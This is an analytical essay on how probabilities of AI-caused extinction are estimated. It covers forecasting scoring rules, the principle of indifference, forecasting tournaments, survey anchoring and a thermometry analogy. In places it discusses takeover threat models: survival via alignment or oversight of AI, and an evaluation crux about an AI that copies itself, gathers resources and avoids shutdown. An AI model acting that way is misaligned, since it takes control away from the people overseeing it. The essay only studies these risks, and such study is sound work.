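### Whether a track record could help

A forecaster who has no past cases or theory to base a probability on can still ask people to trust her track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to predicting extinction. They also argue that if forecaster A puts the risk at 1% and forecaster B puts it at one in a million, A may have the better overall record and still overestimate rare dangers by a factor of 10,000.

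They support this with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G never goes below 1%. F is better, but how many forecasts would F need to have a 95% chance of the better average score?

The answer depends on the scoring rule. Besides Brier's, they consider the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 for rain scores 0.36 if it rains and 1.20 if it doesn't.

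G's lowest forecast is ε, here 0.01. F and G differ only when the true probability is below ε, which happens on a fraction ε of the questions. On those questions, F's expected advantage is roughly proportional to ε under the logarithmic rule, and proportional to ε² under Brier's rule, which squares an error of at most ε. Averaging over all the questions, including those where F and G agree, multiplies the advantage by another ε.

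Chance affects scores far more than F's advantage does. Scores on single questions have a variance of about 0.1, so chance typically moves an average over N questions by √(0.1/N). F's advantage becomes visible only when it exceeds this amount. Ignoring constant factors, that requires 1/√N < ε², or N > 1/ε⁴, for the logarithmic score, and 1/√N < ε³, or N > 1/ε⁶, for the Brier score.

| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
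|---|---|---|
| F's advantage where the two differ | about ε | about ε² |
| F's advantage averaged over all questions | about ε² | about ε³ |
| Forecasts needed | about 1/ε⁴ | about 1/ε⁶ |
| Forecasts needed if ε = 0.01 | 100 million | 1 trillion |

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates rare risks, nobody can detect it from the record.

The mathematics is right, but the huge numbers come largely from assuming that F and G answer different questions. Luck then affects each of them separately and hides the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and the number of questions needed falls to the order of 1/ε² under either rule. With ε = 0.01, that is 10,000, or nearer 100,000 with the constant factors included.

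A simpler test is to count how many events happen among those to which G gave 1%. Out of a thousand, about ten should happen, but only about five will, because the true probabilities average 0.5%. A forecaster who exaggerates ten-thousandfold is even easier to detect. If she gives 1% to 300 unrelated events and none happens, her figures are probably too high, since the chance of that would be only 5% if they were right.

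Very low forecasts are harder to check. Suppose B gives a probability of one in a million to many events whose real probability is one in 10,000. B would have to answer almost 7,000 such questions before there was an even chance that at least one of the events had happened. B's record would look perfect until one did, and B would then receive a severe penalty under the logarithmic score.

A forecaster's record can therefore show whether they habitually exaggerate small risks, at least on questions that get answered within a few years, but not whether that habit, or its absence, carries over to forecasts about AI extinction. This is the reference class problem again, and it is the stronger part of the objection.

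Hickman thinks shorter-term questions about AI can help here, because we should trust people's reassurances less if they are repeatedly surprised by how fast AI improves. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of AI milestones are worth having, but they warn that the milestones people can score are often poor guides to what matters. On Metaculus, more than 1,300 forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, with parity defined by performance on graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted the 96% but denied that it meant much for policy. A forecaster could correctly predict how well AI will do on exams and still have no idea whether people would lose control of an AI.

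Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes forecasts upwards. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives a probability of 0 to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score, so anyone unsure between several figures has reason to lean towards the high ones. She gets the best expected score by reporting the average of the figures she finds plausible, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the median may be closer to what people mean by a belief. If she finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 6% equally plausible, the median is 0.1% and the average is about 2%. But 2% is the correct figure for an expected-value calculation, because the 6% possibility contributes most of the expected loss, so reporting it isn't a bias if the number will be used for a decision.

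### What a government has to justify

The fifth step concerns politics more than statistics. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". They ask for an especially good explanation when a policy imposes large burdens that fall on some people much more than others. Their example is a ban on releasing models openly for anyone to download and run. The ban would hurt researchers and small companies that build on such models, and an official who could only tell them that experts had put the risk at 10% would give them no reason to accept the loss.

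This seems right as a standard for explanations. A minister should have to explain what the danger is, how it would arise and what the restriction would do, and a percentage alone is not an explanation of any of these. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves ask forecasters to publish their evidence and methods with their figures.

The principle is harder to accept if it bans any use of contested forecasts. When a new disease appears, a government may have to decide whether to close its borders while reasonable people still disagree about how far the disease will spread. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar point about the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. They had no large statistical trials to rely on, and risk managers often have to derive rough, disputed probabilities from experts' qualitative judgements.

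It also matters what sort of belief people are rejecting. Political philosophers usually apply the principle to religious and moral doctrines, which evidence is unlikely to settle. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast made about AI. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and judged that the two conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The disagreements came mainly from forecasts and from beliefs about what causes what. Values and definitions played a larger part when the guests discussed AI and human relationships. Podcast guests aren't a sample of the public, but if the result holds more widely, evidence could at least narrow the dispute over extinction.

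Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that there isn't enough evidence yet, so the government should wait before restricting anyone. But a government that permits a dangerous technology also exposes people to a risk they didn't agree to, and those people might also want a justification. Better forecasts wouldn't resolve whether the state owes the same explanation for failing to protect people as for restricting them, because that is a disagreement about political morality.

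### Unreliable in both directions

Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why published estimates may be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, stating a high P(doom) can signal loyalty among people who work on AI safety, and many forecasters belong to communities that already worry about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out the reasons why estimates may be too low. They think the burden of proof is asymmetric because people are using high estimates, but not low ones, to argue for restrictions.

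That is a defensible rule about who has to argue their case first, but it doesn't make the risk low. If past cases, theories and track records can't support an estimate of 10%, they can't support 0.01% either. The philosopher Leonard Dung puts the burden of proof on both sides, since people who confidently expect humanity to survive also have to explain how. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes philosophers who dismiss AI risk because they usually don't make clear whether they think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. The essay's argument about evidence supports neither position.

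The essay goes further than its argument supports. It tells governments to reject restrictions on AI development, which it calls unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. It says a later essay will give the reasons. One reader objected in the comments that someone who thinks forecasts of existential risk are unreliable shouldn't be so confident in this one. Hickman asks by how much restrictions would increase the risk, and an answer would be another probability estimate without a reference class.

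Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This standard rules out any precaution that costs money and has no other benefit, so it isn't neutral. The $1 billion programme of safety tests in the previous section would fail it unless the tests were also useful for something else. The same reader suggested that policies should also do more good than harm if the risk is high, and few policies will meet both standards.

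Like Alexander, Hickman prefers numbers to words such as "negligible". She imagines two people, one who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both say they would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first gives such an attack a 1% chance and, if it happened, would raise the extinction estimate to one in 1,000. The second gives the attack an 80% chance and would raise the extinction estimate to 10.2%. Hickman argues that the sizes of these changes show how differently the two people see the world.

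Her example contains a mistake that helps her case. If the attack has a 1% chance of happening, and a one in 1,000 chance of causing extinction if it does, then it alone adds one in 100,000 to the risk of extinction, so the first person's total can't be as low as one in a million. Nobody could have found this contradiction if that person had called both events "very unlikely".

Giving up numbers doesn't remove the difficulty. One alternative is the precautionary principle, under which decision makers should avoid policies that carry a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Kate Vredenburgh observes that the result of applying it depends on how many decisions one considers together. Each release of a slightly better model adds very little risk, so the principle allows it, but all the releases together may add a lot, and then the principle recommends caution. People who disagree about the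 probability will probably also disagree about how many decisions to consider together.

### Equal chances

Someone who has no evidence might give each possibility the same probability. Philosophers call this the principle of indifference. Like Alexander's 50% for people who know nothing, the resulting probability depends on how you list the possibilities. If a friend may visit by train or by road, the train gets 1/2, but if you list her options as train, car and bus, it gets 1/3.

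The same thing happens with AI extinction. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026) describes four ways humanity might survive. Technical obstacles could keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people could ban the research. If neither happens, powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity (alignment), or people might detect and disable the dangerous systems (oversight). Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%.

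In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on an earlier version of their paper, Grossi (2025) shows how easily this figure changes. He assumes that using AI systems to watch other AI systems works only if alignment has succeeded, and he splits oversight equally into methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. If alignment has failed, only the second half is left, so oversight has a 25% chance of working and a 75% chance of failing. The probability of destruction becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 9.4%. It rises to 10.4% when he adds a third type of oversight, which depends on a successful ban.

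He can also make the figure fall. People may survive in some way that nobody has thought of, so he adds this as a fifth possibility and gives it a 50% chance too, which halves the original 6.25% to about 3.1%. If the fifth possibility is really four separate ways to survive, each with a 50% chance, the figure drops to 0.39%. The highest of these results is more than 25 times the lowest, although no new experiment or observation prompted the changes.

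We don't have to accept all of these steps. Cappelen and his co-authors defined their 50% for oversight as the chance that oversight works after alignment has already failed, so they could keep it at 50% however many types of oversight there are. Grossi himself calls the principle of indifference controversial. But his figures show that an equal division isn't a neutral starting point.

For this reason Grossi adopts Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty and identifies two kinds of uncertainty that the model leaves out. One is uncertainty about which possibilities exist, as with the unknown ways to survive. The other is about what an action will lead to. For example, governments might try to ban powerful AI and fail, after research funding had dried up. Someone would then build it, and people would have to oversee it with outdated methods. The four-part model treats a failed ban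 as merely unhelpful, but a failed ban could make oversight less likely to work.

He concludes that we probably can't give either a number or a range for the probability of destruction, only a figure that depends on what we assume about the unknown possibilities. Dung is more hopeful. A list of ways to survive may leave some out, so the resulting probability of destruction is likely to be too high and can serve as an upper limit. A list of ways to be destroyed may be incomplete too, which makes its result a lower limit. Together, these limits would give a range, but only if the probabilities assigned to the listed possibilities are right, and those are still judgements.

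In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper limit, but they doubt that the limit is far too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party by listing the obvious reasons to stay away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. The list is incomplete, but a friend who doesn't come will usually have one of those reasons. People can be confident about that because they have seen many friends miss parties, but they have no such experience of living alongside machines more capable than themselves.

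## What forecasting experiments show about such estimates

Researchers can study the people who make judgement-based estimates of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose members include Tetlock, ran the biggest such study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and 80 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Over four stages, they made their own forecasts, wrote down their reasons, and revised both while arguing in teams.

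The organisers of a forecasting experiment cannot wait until 2100 to pay people for accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the organisers instead tried bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive arguments and accurately predicted the other participants' forecasts. Rewarding these predictions makes sense if a careful group tends towards the truth, because participants can then best predict the group's forecasts by working out the truth themselves. But if the whole group shares a mistake, the bonuses reward participants for predicting that mistake.

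The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Answers varied far more within each group than between the two medians. Most of the AI experts' answers fell between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. Among superforecasters who gave a figure above zero, the highest figure was about 100 billion times the lowest. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* also reports that between five and eight superforecasters, depending on the cause of extinction, answered exactly zero. They probably meant that the risk was too small to bother with, although a literal zero means that no evidence could ever change their minds.

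Months of argument changed few participants' minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on questions too distant for them to be embarrassed by the answer. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

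Another possible explanation is that participants didn't argue enough. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute announcement, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics. His teammates often took more than a week to reply, and by then he had forgotten the details. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

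### Eight more weeks of argument

The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and one main question. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community suggested the concerned experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31. Both groups could summarize the other side's arguments well.

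At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Six concerned participants had lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. This wasn't anything that the sceptics had told them. So lack of effort can't explain much of the disagreement, at least among these 22 people. (The researchers picked them because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how far apart experts usually are.)

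Participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates, and mostly chose ones that would resolve by 2030. For example, someone who puts the risk at 25% might think an event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. She would lower her estimate to 6.2% if it happened and raise it to 29.7% if it didn't. (The average of these two estimates, weighted by their chances, must equal her current 25%.) The researchers could combine such answers from both sides to calculate how far apart two opponents should expect their estimates to be in 2030.

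One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find an AI system that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Knowing the answer would shrink the gap between the median pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. AI's near-term effects on the economy, though often debated, were a poor crux. The concerned group's best cruxes were about whether researchers can give AI the aims they intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

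Both groups thought powerful AI was likely to arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. The groups disagreed about what would happen next, and how fast. The concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When the researchers asked about the next thousand years, and added outcomes such as AI halving the population or making most people miserable, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%.

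Most of a disagreement by a factor of more than 100 therefore disappeared when the question had a later deadline and a longer list of harms. The researchers changed both together, so it isn't clear which mattered more. The remaining disagreement seems to come from different starting points. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. This is an example of the reference class problem, which remained unresolved after 80 hours of work.

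### One question on two scales

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, and the blogger titotal quotes the results in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Answering in percentages, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% and the chance of extinction caused by AI at 2%.

In a follow-up survey, respondents from the same sample answered on a different scale. They first read ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance that a coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes president of the United States. They then filled in the X in "a 1 in X chance" of extinction. The median answer was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI. The estimate for extinction from any cause had fallen from 5%,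 or 1 in 20, by a factor of 750,000, although the examples contained no information about extinction risk.

titotal blames anchoring, the tendency of an uncertain person to stay close to whatever number she has just seen. In a well-known experiment, people who saw a roulette wheel stop at a high number gave higher estimates of how many African countries belong to the United Nations. Here the median answer was only slightly less likely than a newborn becoming president, which is about what anchoring would produce. The percentage scale probably anchors people too. We mostly meet percentages between 1 and 99, so a person who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write "1%" because it looks like a small number.

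The institute changed the scale and added the examples at the same time, so nobody knows which had the larger effect. Readers of its announcement suggested testing them separately by giving one group the lightning and presidency examples as percentages, and another group the "1 in X" scale with common events such as rolling a die.

The experiment shows that at least one of the two medians must be wildly wrong, but not that 5% is too high. *Public opinion about existential risk*, a survey of 395 Americans, also found a median of 5% for extinction within 100 years, and its respondents were fairly confident in their answers. This agreement does little to settle whether 5% is too high, because people can all make the same error.

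It is unknown whether experts are as easily influenced. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself in the comments, guessed that the effect would be smaller in the tournament, because most of the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to working with odds. That is plausible, but another commenter replied that an effect could be far smaller than this one and still be huge. If the new scale lowered the AI experts' answers by a factor of 1,000, their median would drop from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

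Earlier estimates may also have anchored the tournament participants. Their background material on AI listed seven estimates of the risk, four of which were exactly 5%. The experts' median of 3% isn't far from that. But the superforecasters had the same material and ended up at 0.38%, so the list can't fully explain the participants' estimates.

Experts' answers may also be misreported as answers to a different question. The institute now runs LEAP, a standing panel of experts on AI progress. In a 2025 survey, the institute described slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked panelists what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each description fitted best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, and the institute announced that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a predicted share of votes isn't a probability. A pollster who expects a party to get 55% of the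 vote may be 90% sure that it will win. The institute corrected its wording after critics pointed this out.

Respondents had trouble with the descriptions as well. One critic thought that even the "slow" scenario, in which AI can do about half of all day-long freelance programming jobs, was close to human-level AI. One of the survey's authors replied that some people believed this scenario had already happened.

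### Who takes part

About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many people in that movement worry about extinction, so the organisers may have recruited experts who were already unusually worried. Studying the subject may instead have made the experts worried and then led them to the meetups. About half of the experts also dropped out, and nobody knows what they would have answered.

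A smaller survey shows how much estimates can depend on who is asked. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to a talk at Harvard by Soares about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Before the talk, the median answer among the 89 people who completed both surveys was in the 40% to 60% range for extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power. AI researchers who answered almost the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%.

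The people who attend a talk with that title represent only those who go to such talks, as Kestin and Soares more or less admit. Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised the answers. Because of these two differences, the public and the experts may disagree much less than the figures make it seem.

After about an hour of talk and discussion, the median estimate had risen to the 60–80% range. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. The newcomers changed their estimates more in one evening than most of the tournament's participants did in months of debate. People's estimates probably shift easily until they have formed their own view, and hardly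 at all after that. An audience can also feel some pressure to agree with a speaker, even in an anonymous poll.

### The forecasts that came due

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants had badly underestimated AI. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Language models also did much better than expected on three standard tests:

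| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results all depended on how quickly language models improved, so it is fairer to count the superforecasters' errors as one large mistake than as four. Multiplying their probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 30,000 that all four results would happen, but that calculation assumes the results were independent.

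The experts were closer on AI, but they had expected faster progress in other technologies too, and were wrong about those. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50. The actual price was $7.50. Across all questions in their own fields, the experts were about as accurate as the superforecasters, and both groups did far better than educated members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

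However, individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. These results offer little reassurance about extinction, because a rule that always predicts no change would be right every time until extinction happened.

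The institute had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term estimates to trust, but the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the various long-term risks were all close to zero. People who gave high figures for extinction had done about as well as people who gave low ones. However, 38 questions spread over AI, climate, energy and weapons are a weak test, which could easily have missed a modest relationship. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that human-level AI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

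The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, which may partly explain their low estimate of 0.38%. When the institute asked them to assume that human-level or similarly powerful AI would arrive by 2070, they more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction. But the sceptics in the 2023 project already expected such AI by 2100 and still put existential catastrophe at 0.12%, so better forecasts of AI progress might not have changed forecasters' minds about the danger.

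Three months before the tournament began, some of the researchers warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) that such contests suit existential risk poorly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term stand-ins for the long-term outcome are hard to find.

### What rounding costs

Forecasting experiments give good evidence for precise numbers, though on subjects other than AI risk. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015. The forecasts covered 380 yes-or-no questions about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Intelligence analysts often refuse to give percentages on such matters because they think the detail would be arbitrary. If the analysts are right,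 rounding the forecasts should not make them less accurate.

The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100% into equal bins and moved each forecast to the middle of its bin. With three bins, which correspond roughly to "low", "medium" and "high", a forecast of 70% becomes 83.3%, and so does one of 95%. They then recalculated the Brier scores, where a higher score means a larger error. These are the average increases:

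| Forecasts rounded into | All forecasters | Untrained people working alone | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven bins | 1.9% | 0.5% | 40.4% |
| Three bins | 11.8% | 5.9% | 236.1% |
| Two bins | 31.4% | 15.0% | 562.0% |

Rounding made even the least skilled group less accurate, so the detail in their numbers wasn't arbitrary. The superforecasters' losses look very large partly because their errors were small to begin with. Suppose one of them gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen. Her score is 0.02² = 0.0004. Rounding into three bins changes her estimate to 16.7%, which raises her score to 0.028. That is about 70 times worse but still quite good. On the median question, rounding into three bins raised the superforecasters' error by 55%.

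Most estimates of extinction risk fall in the lowest of the seven bins, 0 to 14%. Rounding small probabilities to the middle of that bin raised the error of forecasters as a whole by 3.4% on average, but slightly lowered it on the median question. Rounding made superforecasters less accurate on both measures. Precision therefore helped least reliably with ordinary forecasters' small probabilities.

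Friedman and colleagues warn that they can't say anything about forecasts several years ahead, as their volunteers made forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed. The events were unique in a sense, since Russia held only one presidential election in 2012. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) note that some people consider every event unique in some way. But there are many elections, so someone who forecasts them can learn from her mistakes. Nobody will ever get this kind of correction on human extinction, so a skilled forecaster's 0.38% may contain no more information than "less than 5%".

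### Levels and proportions

People who gave high estimates for AI in the tournament also tended to give high ones for engineered diseases and nuclear war. This suggests that each number partly reflects a general trait of the respondent, such as a gloomy temperament or a habit of avoiding very small figures. If such a trait raises or lowers all of a person's estimates together, it should matter less when we compare that person's estimates with each other.

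The medians from the tournament and the two public surveys fit this idea:

| Respondents | Extinction by 2100, any cause | Extinction by 2100, from AI | AI as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% | 50% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% | 38% |
| Public, percentages | 5% | 2% | 40% |
| Public, "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million | 50% |

The totals differ by a factor of almost a million, but AI always makes up between 38% and 50% of the total. This may mean very little for the public, because they also gave 2% to extinction from nuclear war, so perhaps they just name a number somewhat below their total for any particular cause. The experts and superforecasters distinguished more sharply between causes. The median estimate for extinction from nuclear war was 0.55% among nuclear experts and 0.074% among superforecasters. Experts and superforecasters therefore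 both rated extinction from AI a little over five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war, although their estimates for each risk differed by a factor of seven or eight.

Comparing the medians of separate questions gives only a crude ratio, and the two groups had argued with each other for months, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation and they could both be wrong. Still, their answers are some evidence about whether AI or nuclear war is more likely to end humanity. They are less useful for judging whether the risk from AI is above 1%, because the experts and superforecasters disagree about that and the public's answer depends on the scale used in the question.

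## What the history of measurement says about crude first numbers

A survey looks like a faulty instrument if the median answer to one of its questions drops by a factor of 750,000 when researchers change the answer scale. Defenders of rough numbers can reply that early instruments are usually faulty, and that scientists developed better ones by working with them. Thermometers, for example, came long before any good theory of heat. On this view, a 10% estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe is a poor first reading that later readings will correct.

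The Social Science Research Building at the University of Chicago bears a saying by the physicist Lord Kelvin, which *Better measurement, better science* (2015) gives as "When you cannot measure, your knowledge is meager and unsatisfactory." Kelvin's original wording, usually traced to an 1883 lecture on electrical units, is milder. *Measurement and Reality* quotes the opening, where he says that someone who can express a thing in numbers knows something about it. He then conceded that knowledge without numbers may be a beginning. He was also talking about electricity, where engineers had a fair idea of what they wanted to measure.

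Frank Knight, who taught at Chicago, supposedly summed up the inscription as "if you cannot measure, measure anyhow". People usually repeat this without a source, so the attribution is unverified, though the remark would be in character for Knight, who wrote *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*. Measuring anyhow did work for temperature.

### How thermometers got better

*Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang, describes why early thermometers were hard to standardize. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that every workman marked his thermometers by his own standards, "without any agreement or reference to one another" (quoted in NYU's *Inventing Temperature* lecture notes). To compare thermometers, people needed fixed points, meaning events that always happen at the same temperature. But nobody could check that an event was a fixed point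 without a thermometer they already trusted.

Boiling water turned out to be a less steady fixed point for thermometers than it first seemed. Water boils at slightly different temperatures in glass and in metal. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, spent weeks shaking the air out of some water and then heated it to about 112 °C before it boiled. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended putting the thermometer in the steam instead, because the temperature of steam varied much less. The committee recommended this before anyone could properly explain why steam was steadier.

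Thermometer makers then had to decide what to do between the fixed points. They could mark 0 where ice melts and 100 where water boils, and divide the space between into equal steps. Thermometers with different liquids then gave different readings, as these figures of Chang's from the NYU notes show:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
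| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At most one of these columns can be right. A thermometer maker sees the height of the liquid, h, and wants the temperature, T, so he needs a rule T = f(h). To find the rule by experiment, he has to compare h with T at many points, so he must already be able to measure T. Chang calls this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means "about laws").

De Luc tried to get round this problem by mixing water. He reasoned that equal amounts at 0 and 100 degrees should give a mixture at 50, so the best thermometer is the one that reads closest to 50, and he chose mercury. But warming water from 10 to 20 degrees may take a different amount of heat from warming it from 80 to 90, and one needs a good thermometer to find out. This flaw came up in the discussion of *on inventing temperature and the realness of properties*, a LessWrong post by a staff member of METR, an organisation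 that evaluates AI systems, where a commenter had suggested the same method.

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that assumed much less. If a type of thermometer shows the real temperature, two thermometers of that type must agree. He compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass, and at high temperatures their readings differed, because the glass expands too. Air thermometers filled to different pressures agreed much better, so he preferred them.

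Regnault's test can rule out a thermometer, but it can't prove one right, because instruments can agree and still be wrong, like two clocks that run equally slow. He could also have kept varying other things forever. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* notes that at some point he had to judge that the agreement was good enough to build on.

Kelvin later defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, and calculated his first version of the scale from Regnault's observations. He and James Joule then used the theory to work out how far air thermometers were off. Regnault's air thermometer, which nobody had proved right, had helped produce the theory that corrected it. Chang calls this epistemic iteration. The HPS Podcast, in an interview with him, describes it as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of the inquiry to correct it.

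It didn't always go so smoothly. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank. By his conversion, cast iron melted at nearly 18,000 °F, about 16,000 degrees too high. His critics timed how long hot objects took to cool or measured how much air expanded. According to Chang, in a passage quoted in the NYU notes, their standards were as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other.

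The last part of the story is encouraging for people who work on AI risk, because they have only weak methods. But the critics' methods could fail in different ways. Agreement among five surveys is much weaker evidence if the surveys cover overlapping groups of people who have read the same books.

### Whether AI risk estimates can improve the same way

Thermometer makers could boil water again the next day, compare instruments, and count on the steam being just as hot. Some quantities that matter for AI risk can be checked in similar ways. An evaluator can give an AI model the same programming tasks twice, then try a second set meant to test the same skill, and see whether the results agree. A saved copy of a model doesn't improve between tests. Incidents such as AI-assisted fraud are harder to measure, because nobody can repeat them and the count goes up when more people use AI or report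 problems. Still, two teams can count the same year's incidents and compare their lists.

The LessWrong post argues that even capability is harder to measure than temperature. If one model is better at writing Python and another at translating Latin, which one is more capable depends on the tasks you care about. It's also unclear whether to test the model alone or with the software that helps it do useful work. According to the post, scientists look for agreement between different measures because it suggests that one real thing lies behind them. The agreement is better evidence when the measures work differently and agree over a wide range of cases, because two separate properties can rise together for a while and then diverge. Exam results and the ability to do a job unsupervised might diverge in this way.

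The probability of a single catastrophe is much harder to measure, because nobody can rerun the century. The instruments are people and questionnaires, and they do badly when we compare them with one another. Mercury thermometers failed Regnault's test by a few degrees, while the public survey failed a similar test by a factor of several hundred thousand. Experts and superforecasters agreed much more closely on how the risk from AI compares with that from nuclear war than on the size of either, so comparing dangers may work better than estimating each one separately.

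The probability also changes over time. It falls if governments respond well and rises if companies rush, and the estimate itself may change it. If an estimate of 10% frightened governments into acting, and careful people estimated 3% ten years later, that wouldn't show that the 10% was wrong. A cold thermometer also cools the water it is measuring, but a physicist can calculate by how much.

And if de Finetti was right that probability isn't an objective property of the world, estimates have no true value to approach. They could still improve as people learn more about what AI systems can do and how they behave. But the improvement would come from new evidence about parts of the problem, since no one will later be able to measure the overall risk and see how far off the 10% was.

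### Theory first

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn questioned Kelvin's motto in a 1961 paper, *The Function of Measurement in Modern Physical Science*. He argued that scientists rarely discover laws by collecting numbers and looking for patterns. They usually do a lot of qualitative work first, and measurement becomes fruitful once they can use a theory to decide what to measure. Fisher's *Kuhn and Measurement* quotes Kuhn's remark that scientists often can't get useful figures "until they know what numbers they should be making nature yield".

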